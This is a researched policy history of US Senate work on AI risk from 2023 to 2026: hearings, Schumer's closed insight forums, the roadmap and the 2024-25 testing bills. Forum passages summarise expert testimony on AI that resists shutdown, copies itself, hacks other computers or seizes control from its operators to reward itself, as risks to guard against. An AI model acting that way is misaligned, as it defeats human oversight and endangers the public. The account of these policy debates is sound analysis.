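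The May transcript gives little support to the complaint that senators neglected present harms. Hawley's list of the risks he had heard about included lost jobs, invasions of privacy, manipulation of people's behavior and opinions, and damage to elections, but not extinction. Near the end, Marcus remarked that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". The complaint fits the July hearing better, but even there the first round of questions was about elections. Amodei argued that lawmakers did not have to choose between dangers, because a testing regime set up for one could later cover others. The Future of Life Institute's statement on the hearing, *US Senate Hearing ‘Oversight of AI’* (Aguirre, 2023), similarly named discrimination and disinformation alongside catastrophic risks as reasons to regulate.

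### What Blumenthal and Hawley concluded

Blumenthal's views changed considerably in ten weeks. In May he called lost jobs his biggest nightmare and warned that a new agency could easily fail. In July he opened with human extinction and machines that resist being turned off, and said he had concluded that the country needed a regulatory body. He wanted it to license companies doing high-risk work and fund research on countermeasures. He also proposed independent testing, limits on the use of AI in elections and nuclear warfare, and disclosure of what models could not do.

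Blumenthal sometimes made the witnesses sound more certain than they were. He told them that they all seemed to agree superhuman AI was perhaps "just a couple of years away". Amodei had given two to three years for biological misuse, and replied that truly autonomous AI would take longer, though perhaps not much longer. Bengio said it might take a couple of decades. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, his office's public account of the hearing, began with a nearer-term concern, election security.

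Hawley was more interested in who would own the technology. His nightmare was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI. He questioned Amodei about Google's investment in Anthropic, which the press had put at $300 million for at least 10 percent of the company, and about Kenyan contractors who had screened violent and abusive text for ChatGPT for as little as $1.46 an hour. His priorities for legislation were workers, children, consumers and national security. He did not endorse a licensing agency in either hearing. In May he had said one might work, then immediately proposed lawsuits as an alternative. His support for licensing in September was therefore a real change, or at least a concession to Blumenthal.

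### The framework of September 2023

The transcripts show where each of the framework's five main items had come up before, but they can't prove that the senators got any of them from a witness.

| Framework item | Where it came up at the hearings |
|---|---|
| Licensing by an independent body | Altman proposed licensing in May; Marcus supported it, and Bengio asked for licenses in July |
| Legal liability for harm | Hawley proposed a right to sue in May; Montgomery favored a reasonable-care standard, and Bengio wanted liability |
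| Limits on exports to rival countries | Amodei wanted to keep AI technology away from "bad actors" |
| Transparency | Marcus and Montgomery asked for disclosure of training data; Russell wanted a right to know when one is dealing with a machine |
| Protection of children | Ossoff warned Altman about harm to children; Hawley named them as a priority |

Of the framework's provisions, licensing is the most clearly linked to the witnesses' testimony, and the export limits are less clearly linked. Hawley had asked Amodei whether the United States should restrict imports of components made in China. Amodei said he knew little about that and was more concerned about where American technology ended up. The export limits followed Amodei's concern more closely than Hawley's question.

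It was mainly the senators who raised child protection. Marcus gave an example of a chatbot endangering a child, but no witness made protecting children a main request. Several members of the subcommittee had worked for years on the harm social media does to children, and they brought that experience to AI. The senators also raised liability first, having introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act a few weeks before the July hearing. Section 230 shields internet platforms from many lawsuits over what their users post, and the bill aimed to stop AI companies from claiming the same protection.

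The five items did not include one of the witnesses' most common requests, public money for research on safety or on measuring danger. Marcus and all three July witnesses had asked for it, and Blumenthal himself had wanted the new body to fund countermeasures.

Unlike the liability bill, the framework had no legal text to vote on, so senators could praise it without settling the hardest questions. Ossoff had told Altman that any law would need a section defining what it regulated. Altman had offered two criteria, computing power and dangerous capabilities, which would not necessarily cover the same models. A bill's drafters would have had to choose between them or combine them, and also decide who ran the licensing body, what it could spend and how it could punish a company that ignored it.

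Neither Blumenthal and Hawley's framework nor their liability bill had become law when that Congress ended in January 2025. By then Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, had moved much of the Senate's discussion of AI into closed forums. Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill on evaluating advanced AI later in 2025.

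## The closed AI forums of 2023 and the roadmap of 2024

On June 21, 2023, five weeks after Altman asked senators for a licensing agency, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer announced that he would bring AI experts to Congress for a series of "insight forums". That autumn, he and three colleagues held nine forums closed to the press and the public, including one on "doomsday scenarios". In May 2024, the four senators published a roadmap for AI legislation. They set a spending goal of at least $32 billion a year, but mostly asked Senate committees to look into extreme risk.

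### Why Schumer wanted private sessions

Schumer presented his plan, the SAFE Innovation framework, in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington policy institute (transcript in CSIS, 2023). SAFE stood for security, accountability, "foundations" (democratic values, and elections above all) and explainability. Innovation was to be the "North Star", and he argued that safety rules would serve innovation because, without them, a frightened public might slow AI down or halt it. The dangers he listed were lost jobs, misinformation, new weapons and "the risk of being unable to manage this technology altogether". He said little more about the last danger and spent far longer on jobs and elections.

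Schumer thought AI would have changed by the time Congress learned enough about it through hearings, where senators have five minutes each for questions, often on different subjects. Congress had a long history with labor, health care and defense but almost none with AI, and even experts weren't sure which questions lawmakers should ask. At his forums, experts with opposing views would argue with each other while senators listened, "doing years of work in a matter of months". Committees would still hold hearings and write the bills. Schumer told his host that legislation would take months. He also promised "an open process", by which he seems to have meant a wide range of guests.

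The four organizers, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, had already arranged three private educational briefings for senators that summer. The third was the first classified briefing for all senators on AI alone. In June, Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which monitors governments' AI policies, objected in a letter to Schumer written with the youth group Encode Justice. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) recalls that the letter asked him to release the briefing materials and open future meetings to the public. Their objection was stronger for the first two briefings, since Schumer could hardly have opened a classified session.

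### Nine forums in twelve weeks

Schumer's co-hosts were Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. They moderated the forums and invited every senator, along with Senate staff. The fullest independent account, *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023), published by the news site Tech Policy Press, reconstructs each session from official statements and interviews with guests.

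| Date in 2023 | Topic | Guests |
|---|---|---|
| September 13 | Opening forum | 22 |
| October 24 | Innovation | 21 |
| November 1 | Workforce | 15 |
| November 1 | High-impact uses, such as lending and health care | 16 |
| November 8 | Elections and democracy | 18 |
| November 8 | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| November 29 | Transparency, intellectual property and copyright | 19 |
| December 6 | Risk, alignment and doomsday scenarios | 17 |
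| December 6 | National security | 21 |

These figures come from Miller and add up to 165 places, counting a few people twice because they attended two forums. The working group lists 31 names for the opening forum, including several pairs from the same organization, such as Mark Zuckerberg and Nick Clegg of Meta.

Industry supplied 44 of the 108 guests at the first six forums, less than half. Nearly 40 came from civil society, a category that included unions and think tanks, and 14 came from universities. But companies were best represented at the opening forum, which also drew the most senators. About 60 percent of its guests were prominent technology figures, among them Zuckerberg, Altman and Elon Musk. More than 65 senators attended, and they were not allowed to ask questions. Attendance then fell, with eleven senators besides the hosts coming to at least part of the November 8 forums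 and five to the one on November 29. Companies also dominated the final forum, on national security, where the 21 guests included two civil liberties groups and one union.

At the opening forum, every guest raised a hand when Schumer asked whether government should regulate AI. Some wanted a new agency, while others preferred existing bodies such as NIST. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, told reporters afterwards that she had expected "a nothingburger" but had learned a lot. In late November, Young said the guests had disagreed about the role of government less than he had expected.

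The guests agreed most specifically about funding. According to the working group, everyone at the second forum wanted the government to spend at least as much as the National Security Commission on AI had recommended: $8 billion in fiscal 2024, $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion a year from 2026. Many of those guests ran AI companies, invested in them or did university research, so they had an interest in higher spending. But the guests also included Max Tegmark, a physicist who had helped write the open letter calling for a six-month pause. Tegmark (2023) gave the senators five policy recommendations in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*.

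### The doomsday forum

Of the seventeen guests on the morning of December 6, seven came from companies and investment firms, five from universities, and five from advocacy groups, think tanks and a labor federation. OpenAI sent Aleksander Madry, its head of preparedness, and Anthropic sent its co-founder Jared Kaplan. Bengio and Russell, who had testified at the July hearing, also attended. Miller found more guests and staff in the room than usual, but only six senators: the four hosts plus Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Alex Padilla of California. That was one more than had attended the public hearing in July.

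Schumer said he did not want "to cause panic" but to consider what guardrails, "if any", could prevent long-term harm. In his prepared remarks, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), he raised the possibility of a new pathogen and of an AI so capable that people would see it as a "digital god". He asked whether other countries would slow down if the United States did. He also asked the guests to avoid the usual comparisons of AI to fire, electricity, nuclear power or bioweapons, though Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs the investment firm AI Fund, had likened it to electricity in his written statement.

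He then gave each guest thirty seconds or less to state a "p(doom)", the field's slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, and a "p(hope)". Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, gave a figure in the double digits. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, put AI alongside other hypothetical dangers, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator. Russell rejected the question, telling Miller that it made no sense to forecast the outcome like the weather because people would decide it.

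Russell also said that several guests had answered zero, and that they were almost exactly the ones with a financial interest in AI. The Senate did not publish the answers, so nobody outside the room can check this. In his written statement, Ng instead accused large companies of exaggerating the danger to win rules that would keep out competitors, and nonprofits of having "a financial incentive to create phantoms" that they could raise money to fight. Both men may have been right about some people, but a speaker's motives are weak evidence about the size of the danger.

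#### The case for stopping dangerous systems

Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, called catastrophic outcomes "a distinct possibility, not a remote one". He described three ways an AI system might end up with a harmful goal. Someone might deliberately tell it to preserve itself above all else. Its developers might fail to build in the limits they intended, since nobody knew how to do that reliably. Or the system might learn to value the reward signal used in its training and take control from its operators to reward itself. He also described a slower route, in which organizations hand more and more decisions to AI because their competitors do.

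Bengio had asked for licenses in July. In December he wanted developers to show that a potentially catastrophic system would be safe before they finished training it, with the burden of proof on the company, as it is for a new drug. Since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, the government would use the amount of computing as a first sign of danger and adjust the threshold over time. A regulator would have a one-way off-switch and would decide whether a company could release a very powerful model for anyone to download. Bengio noted that researchers had removed the safety protections from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

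Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, also wanted developers to prove safety before release. He conceded that "safe" was too vague for a law, so he proposed starting with a few "red lines". Companies would have to prove that a system would not copy itself, break into other computers, reveal classified information or defame real people. This is more concrete than a general duty, but on a literal reading it would have taken ChatGPT off the market. Russell himself listed defamation among the things existing chatbots did, and he thought nobody understood how they worked. He thought the pressure on companies would be useful, as with the recalls he had proposed in July.

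Bourgon (2023), in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, went furthest, arguing that if developers built AI smarter than people before solving alignment, the problem of giving a system the goals its makers intend, "the most likely outcome" was human extinction. He did not think the systems of 2023 posed that threat. He proposed an office to license frontier development and an international coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed it was safe. Governments would enforce this by controlling hardware. They would start with a registry of advanced chips and eventually restrict those chips to a limited number of monitored computing centers, with no exception for any military.

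He also spotted a gap in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order required developers to report the results of their safety evaluations, but it was unclear whether they had to run any. A rule that required only reporting would give a company a reason not to test. Bourgon (2023) recalled in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* that one of his main points at the forum was that the methods of the past fifty years would not work for future general AI systems.

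#### The case against

In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng (2023) wanted Congress to regulate the uses of AI and leave the technology alone. He argued that governments regulate medical devices and weapons, not electric motors above a certain horsepower. A small model can also give bad medical advice, so the amount of computing used to build a model is a poor measure of its danger. He wanted the heaviest duties to fall on products with the most users.

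He saw no plausible path to extinction and offered a calculation, which he called hypothetical, to show how agencies might study the question. He estimated the chance, over the next hundred years, that

- a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity, at less than 1 in 1,000;
- other AI systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it, at less than 1 in 100;
- it gains the means to kill everyone, at less than 1 in 100.

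Multiplying these figures gives 1 in 10 million. The method is sound if each figure is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have already happened. A critic would doubt that they are, because if one leading system has gone wrong, others trained in the same way may share the flaw, and a system that has escaped notice may be quite good at manipulating people. If each step had a 1 in 10 chance, the result would be 1 in 1,000, ten thousand times higher. Ng's figure also covers only one scenario, while Bourgon was describing what would follow if developers built a smarter-than-human system too early.

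Ng wrote that AI might offer advice on making biological weapons, but that the laboratory work would remain hard. He also expected a warning sign, because drug companies would probably learn to produce many new cures cheaply before a terrorist with few resources could design a disease.

Omaar (2023), in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, considered it misleading to claim that AI developers are playing God. Omaar argued that new technologies often prompt people to say that humanity has acquired a power it cannot control, and that policymakers should stay clear-eyed about such claims. That history is a reason for care, but earlier false alarms don't show that this one is false. Other guests wanted Congress to start with existing harms. Okezue Bell, president of the advocacy group Fidutam, told Miller that discrimination and disinformation might "snowball" into much larger dangers.

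Ng and Bourgon did both want more money for NIST to study AI risks, Ng because he expected the work to show which fears were unfounded and Bourgon because he expected it to find dangerous abilities.

#### What the senators said afterwards

Schumer told reporters that the panelists had taken a calmer approach than many experts who warn about AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. But in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) said everyone could agree that "we must create and enforce guardrails" against short-term and long-term risks. He also called alignment research "key to decreasing existential risk" and said the federal government should help ensure it happened quickly.

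Schumer probably overstated the agreement. Ng, who saw no path to extinction, probably didn't think alignment research was key to preventing it. Schumer also said that competition among open-source developers could improve safety, but Bengio and Russell had both warned about powerful models that anyone can download.

Rounds told the press it was time "for the committees to actually step in". Axios (2023) had reported that week that industry and policymakers hoped the sessions would lay the groundwork for legislation in 2024.

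### The roadmap of May 2024

The roadmap is 31 pages long, including ten pages of guest lists and forum summaries. The working group presented it as a set of areas of consensus for the Senate to consider, and it has no legal force.

The largest number in the roadmap is the commission's $32 billion a year for non-defense AI innovation, which the senators wanted Congress to reach "as soon as possible". They also asked the Appropriations Committee to draft emergency spending to close the gap between current funding and that level sooner. Their priorities included research at several agencies, chip design, robotics, NIST's testing work and the new US AI Safety Institute. The senators did not divide the $32 billion among these items, so appropriators could have met the goal while spending very little on safety. A separate list for defense included work on AI-enhanced biological, chemical and nuclear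 threats, and facilities to evaluate models.

Most of the roadmap's passages on extreme risk are in two sections. In the section on safeguards, the senators encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that failed to meet industry standards. They favored rules based on what a model can do, with substitute measures where tests are not good enough. They also asked committees to work out which circumstances "would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation", accepting that Congress might one day make testing compulsory but not saying when.

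The roadmap's national security section covers artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The senators noted that experts do not agree on a definition. They asked committees to write a better one, estimate how likely AGI is and how large its risks would be, and then develop a policy. Schumer had convened the December forum partly to discuss those risks. The roadmap does not mention the federal assessment of catastrophic threats that Congress ordered in 2022, which was overdue by the time the roadmap came out.

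In a bolder proposal, the senators asked committees to decide when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should treat it as classified, as the Energy Department does with nuclear weapons information. Classification would affect a company far more than a testing rule, but the senators again left the criteria to others.

The senators also left nearly everything else to committees, which they usually identified only as "the relevant committees". The bills they endorsed by name or number concerned research facilities, prize competitions, small-business loans, job statistics and a review of financial regulation. They did not mention the licensing framework that Blumenthal and Hawley had published eight months earlier. They asked committees to consider whether new liability standards were needed.

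#### How the forum's proposals fared

| Issue | Bengio, Russell and Bourgon | Ng | Roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | Bengio and Russell put it on developers | Agencies should first work out which risks are real | Companies should test; committees should consider when to require it |
| What triggers rules | Bengio would start with computing power | A product's use and number of users | A model's capabilities |
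| Power to stop a system | All three wanted the government to have it | Not for models as such | No proposal |
| Downloadable models | Bengio would let a regulator decide | Protect them from burdensome rules | Committees should investigate |
| Advanced chips | Bourgon wanted a registry and monitored sites | No proposal | Committees should study security features built into chips |
| Smarter-than-human AI | Bourgon would wait for scientific consensus | No plausible path to extinction | Committees should define AGI and assess it |

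In the roadmap, the senators chose capabilities as the basis for rules. In doing so, they accepted that a model itself might need regulating whatever its use, an idea Ng opposed. But they adopted none of the powers that the other three considered essential. Their summary of the forum also omits licensing, the off-switch and the proposed international coalition. It records that guests "varied substantially" in their concern and mostly agreed that more research and collaboration were needed.

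The roadmap was weaker even than Schumer's own closing remarks. In December he had wanted enforced guardrails, but in May he and his colleagues encouraged companies to follow industry standards. He had also called for alignment research, but the roadmap contains only a general request for research on the risks of AI capabilities. The eighth forum's title included the words "alignment" and "doomsday", but the roadmap's section on that subject is headed "Safeguarding Against AI Risks". The roadmap was probably weaker because two Democrats and two Republicans could publish only what all four accepted, and money was easier to agree on than regulation.

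### The dispute over closed doors

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, attended the opening forum and called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for making law. She asked why even the press had to stay outside. Hickok and Rotenberg renewed the criticism on November 30, 2026, as Senate Democrats were choosing a new leader. They argued that executives had been given extraordinary access, that the Senate had released no comprehensive record, and that the resulting report emphasized funding and contained little about guardrails.

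The organizers defended the closed format by arguing that people speak more freely in private. According to the working group, they wanted an "unvarnished discussion" among groups that rarely talk to each other, and a setting in which experts could challenge one another. After the opening forum, Schumer said the guests had "talked to each other unvarnished", as recorded in the Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*. He had said in June that AI policy had to stay outside the usual partisan fights. Lummis's remark suggests that at least one skeptical senator learned something, and the seventeen experts probably would not have answered the p(doom) question as freely on television.

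However, the format did not solve the time problem Schumer had raised. The doomsday forum lasted two hours, or about seven minutes per guest before accounting for the senators' own speaking time. Guests at the forum on high-impact uses told Miller that they had felt rushed and that the head of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, had received a notable share of the time.

The complaint about the record is partly right. No transcript of any forum is public. But the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists written statements from fifteen of that forum's seventeen guests, and the roadmap's appendix links to a sixteenth. The appendix links to no statements from the opening forum, which had the most senators and the most famous executives.

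Hickok and Rotenberg also blame the closed doors for the failure of AI legislation, arguing that the press and public never understood the proposals well enough to demand action. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. The evidence that secrecy was the cause is thin. Blumenthal and Hawley held their hearings in public that same year, with transcripts and wide coverage, and their framework did not become law either. It is easier to defend the narrower criticism that the closed forums left less of a public record. Anyone can still look up what Altman told Blumenthal in May 2023, but not what his colleague Madry said when Schumer asked for his p(doom).

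## The extreme-risk bills of 2024

In the same week of April 2024, two groups of senators proposed different ways for the government to test advanced AI models. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and three colleagues wanted the federal government to be able to keep a dangerous model off the market. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who then chaired the Commerce Committee, and Todd Young wanted voluntary standards and tests. The full Senate did not vote on either proposal.

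### The framework of April 2024

On April 16, Romney, Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas) and Angus King (I-Maine) sent a framework to Schumer's working group, which published its roadmap a month later. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Reed's office, they called it the first framework in Congress to deal only with extreme risks from AI. They feared that terrorists, hostile governments or less skilled criminals would use a future model to help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack. Romney spoke of "enormous risks to national security and our humanity at large", but the framework covered only the misuse of AI, not the loss of human control over it.

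The full text of the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) is in AGORA, an online archive of AI policies. The framework covered a model only if the developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it, the threshold in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The model also had to be general-purpose or intended for work in bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development.

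Developers would need a license before releasing such a model. The licensing body would judge only whether the safeguards against the four dangers were good enough. It could let a developer publish a low-risk model for anyone to download and restrict a riskier one to vetted customers. The senators had not decided who should issue the licenses, but they suggested the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a joint body like the committee that screens foreign investments.

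The senators asked for comments by May 17. That day MIRI, whose chief executive had spoken at the doomsday forum, praised the framework but asked them to cover loss of control as well. Its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) argued that increasingly autonomous systems could cause a catastrophe even when well-meaning people used them.

### From a license to a review

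On December 19, 2024, the four senators and Maggie Hassan (D-New Hampshire) turned the framework into a bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024). They chose the Commerce Department to house an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, led by a Senate-confirmed official. The bill would authorize $50 million for the office and let it hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil-service rules. Agencies with relevant expertise, such as the Energy Department and the National Security Agency, would each lend it at least one employee.

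| | Framework, April 2024 | Bill, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Four options | New office in the Commerce Department |
| Risks | Biological, chemical, nuclear, cyber | The same, plus radiological |
| Chips and computing | Sellers report large purchases or use and vet customers | Sellers vet foreign customers; owners report large data centers |
| Before training | Developer notifies the overseer | No notice |
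| During development | Safeguards and cybersecurity | Required standards for both; developer reports on following them |
| Before release | License, with tiers | Developer tests the model and submits results; the office may review it and ban release |

The most important change was replacing a license, which requires a developer to wait for the government's permission, with a review. Under the bill, the developer had to test its own model and submit the results, but the office could choose whether to examine them. FedScoop (2024) described this as a "take-home test".

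The threshold could also have gone out of date, a problem Altman had raised in 2023. Under the bill, the commerce secretary would recommend changes at least every two years, but only Congress could make them.

### What one developer would have had to do

If the bill had become law on the day its sponsors introduced it, the Commerce Department would have had to open the office by mid-June 2025. The office would have had until December 19, 2025, to issue its testing standards, design the evaluation and write its regulations. For a developer planning to train a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations, starting in January 2026, that deadline would have fallen shortly before the training run.

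A developer that owned a data center capable of 10^20 operations per second would have had to report the center's location and the owner's name. Such a center could do this training in about 23 days at full speed, though real training would take longer.

From the time it began preparing the training data, the developer would have had to follow the office's standards for reducing the listed risks, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The developer would also have had to protect the model from theft, following standards from the cybersecurity agency CISA, and report to the office on both risk reduction and security. But the bill applied only to models "accessible to users in the United States", so a lawyer might have argued that it did not cover unfinished models because users could not yet access them.

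After training a model, the developer would run the office's evaluation, which would compare what a person could do with and without the model. If the model brought a novice much closer to making a nerve agent, for example, the developer would need strong safeguards to satisfy the office.

On June 1, the developer submits the results with a written notice. If the office accepts the notice that day and decides to review the model, it has until late August to finish and five more days to announce the result. The office can ban the release if it finds a national security risk that the developer has not done enough to reduce. The developer can then add safeguards and ask for another review, or appeal to the commerce secretary. Either could take another 90 days, so a model that finished training in April might not reach the public until December.

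However, the bill set no waiting period. Unless the secretary added one by regulation, the developer could apparently have released the model on June 2, while the office was still reading the results. A ban in September would do little about a model that people had already downloaded. The prison term of up to ten years applied only to someone who knowingly released a model after a ban. Breaking any other rule could cost up to $1 million a day, so a developer that released a model and ran the required evaluation 90 days late might owe $90 million.

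The bill also defined deployment as giving outsiders access, so a company could have used a model internally indefinitely without running the evaluation, even if the model was good at breaking into computers. That makes some sense in a bill about misuse, but it leaves out much of the danger MIRI had raised. The sponsors did not take up MIRI's request. They barred the office from requiring evaluations for anything except the listed risks, and asked it to study new dangers and report to Congress within three years. The short list probably helped politically, because companies would know the office could not start testing for bias or misinformation.

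The sponsors said they did not want to keep new companies out of the market. But anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further for a particular purpose, counted as a developer, so a startup that adapted a large downloadable model might have had the same duties as the company that built it.

### The voluntary alternative

Cantwell and Young introduced the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act on April 18, two days after Romney's group published its framework. They wanted to write the AI Safety Institute into law. The Commerce Department had created the institute within NIST under Biden's executive order, which a later president could cancel. The other sponsors included Hickenlooper, Schumer and the Republicans Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Roger Wicker of Mississippi and Mike Rounds.

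The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) contains both the original bill and the committee's version. In both, the institute would help companies and agencies develop voluntary practices for assessing AI but would gain no enforcement power. It would study systems using public information and whatever companies chose to share.

The bill covered many of the dangers that concerned Romney. NIST and the Energy Department would run a testing program, in classified facilities if necessary. The program would give priority to autonomous cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. But no company would have to submit a model, so a developer that expected a bad result could decline testing.

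The two bills could have worked together, since Romney's relied on the institute to advise developers. But without something like Romney's review office, the institute could have found a model dangerous and been unable to stop its release.

The committee's version also put less emphasis on safety. In the original, the institute would research how to measure models' safety, help agencies track incidents in which AI caused harm, and write guidelines for "safe" development. The committee dropped the first two from the institute's list of functions and replaced "safe" with "reliable and secure".

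### Cruz and the July markup

The committee had pulled the bill from a markup in May, according to DLA Piper. On July 30, the day before the rescheduled session, Axios (2024) reported that disputes over policy and scheduling had delayed the bill several times. Ted Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, had filed dozens of amendments, including one to replace the whole bill. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) recorded that it approved the bill by voice vote, so there is no record of how each senator voted. At the same session, senators voted 19 to 7 for a bill to create a national AI research resource.

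In 2024 Cruz said that AI's existential dangers were "all theoretical", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. He argued that companies exaggerated the danger, placed former employees in government to write the rules, and then welcomed regulation that protected them from competitors, and he warned that heavy regulation would help China. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quoted him as saying the bill would establish "a radical AI Safety Institute". By November 2026, he was hoping for agreement on catastrophic risk.

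OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft did endorse the bill in the week of the vote, according to the newsletter Transformer. But a voluntary institute could hardly keep a competitor out of the market, so Cruz's argument works better against a licensing plan like the one in Romney's framework. He made a stronger objection when he said that Biden had asked NIST to guide the standards other agencies would use to regulate AI, since a voluntary standard can become a rule if a regulator adopts it.

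The committee accepted two of his amendments. One would have the White House forbid federal agencies to promote any of 13 ideas about race, sex and AI, including the idea that developers should check their systems for unequal effects on different groups. The other would bar people linked to large technology companies from working on AI policy, according to Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024). The text of that amendment that the committee sent to the Senate is milder, and would require outside fellows and contractors to certify that they were not doing work reserved for government employees, and inspectors general to audit who paid them. The committee rejected his proposal to require congressional approval for technology agreements with foreign governments.

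### Why neither bill reached a floor vote

The Romney bill's sponsors introduced it too late, 15 days before that Congress ended. The American Institute of Physics page *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024) lists the bill's introduction as the only action. The sponsors can hardly have expected a vote. They more likely wanted to leave a text for the next Congress, although Romney, who had not run for re-election, would no longer be there to promote it.

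The Cantwell-Young bill had more time. After the July markup, Axios (2024) expected action on the Senate floor in September. But Cantwell did not formally report the bill to the Senate until December 18, four and a half months after her committee approved it, and the Congress ended 16 days later. No reason for the delay is on record.

Explanations for the lack of progress on AI varied. An industry source told Axios before the markup that Cruz's amendments could take hours that other senators did not want to spend. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the wider AI negotiations. In August, Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) predicted that the bills would probably fail because the recess and the election left little time. The law firm guessed that Schumer planned to attach AI measures to bills that had to pass by the end of the year.

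No year-end bill authorized the institute. It still lacked formal authorization in June 2026, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Competition for space in those bills may have been one reason, since many other unfinished measures also depended on them to pass.

The election probably hurt the bill too. The Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, and once Trump had won, senators who disliked the institute had good reason to wait for January, when Cruz would take over the committee. But four Republicans had sponsored the bill, so the dispute was not purely partisan. With only days left, Schumer would have needed unanimous consent to pass it, which Cruz alone could have blocked. Whether anyone asked him is not publicly known.

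### CAISI without a law of its own

The institute continued after both bills died. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He did not need Congress's permission because no statute had set the institute's name or mission. A later secretary could presumably change its work again or close it.

The Trump administration now also wants CAISI written into law. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in January 2026 that this was an important part of the administration's plans for AI, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. He wanted CAISI to concentrate on standards. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reported that Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn reintroduced their bill on February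 26, with CAISI in place of the institute.

The House Science Committee approved a separate bill from Jay Obernolte in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported in July that the vote was unanimous and that the bill would give CAISI $20 million a year. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. Obernolte thought it would eventually need closer to $100 million.

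Senators returned to the idea of Commerce Department testing in their autumn 2026 drafts. But unless Congress passes one of the pending bills before January 2027, CAISI will still have no law of its own when the new Congress begins.

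## The state-law vote and the evaluation bill of 2025

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a plan to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. In September Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require the developers of the largest models to take part in federal testing, but it was still in committee in June 2026. During 2025 Congress passed a law on sexual images and set up a Pentagon committee on future AI, but it passed no general requirement for frontier developers to test their models.

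### The moratorium fight

Ted Cruz, by then chair of the Commerce Committee, suggested a pause on state AI laws at a hearing in May 2025. Sam Altman told him it was hard to imagine how OpenAI would "comply with 50 different sets of regulation", according to PBS. Two years earlier, Altman had asked senators for a federal licensing agency. The two positions are compatible, since a company may prefer one federal regulator to fifty state ones, but Cruz was not offering a federal regulator.

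On May 22 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill, 215 to 214, with a clause that barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority without a filibuster, but senators can challenge any provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A plain ban on state laws was open to that challenge, so Cruz rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money.

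Senators disagreed about how much money was at stake. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the Senate version would have barred states that regulate AI only from a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said it put the whole $42 billion federal broadband program at risk. Divided equally among the states, $500 million is $10 million each, which a large state could give up fairly easily, but $42 billion is $840 million each, and few governors would refuse that to keep an AI law. Cantwell was leading the opposition and had reason to use the bigger number, but Axios (2025) found Republicans who also worried about the grants or thought their own states had good AI laws.

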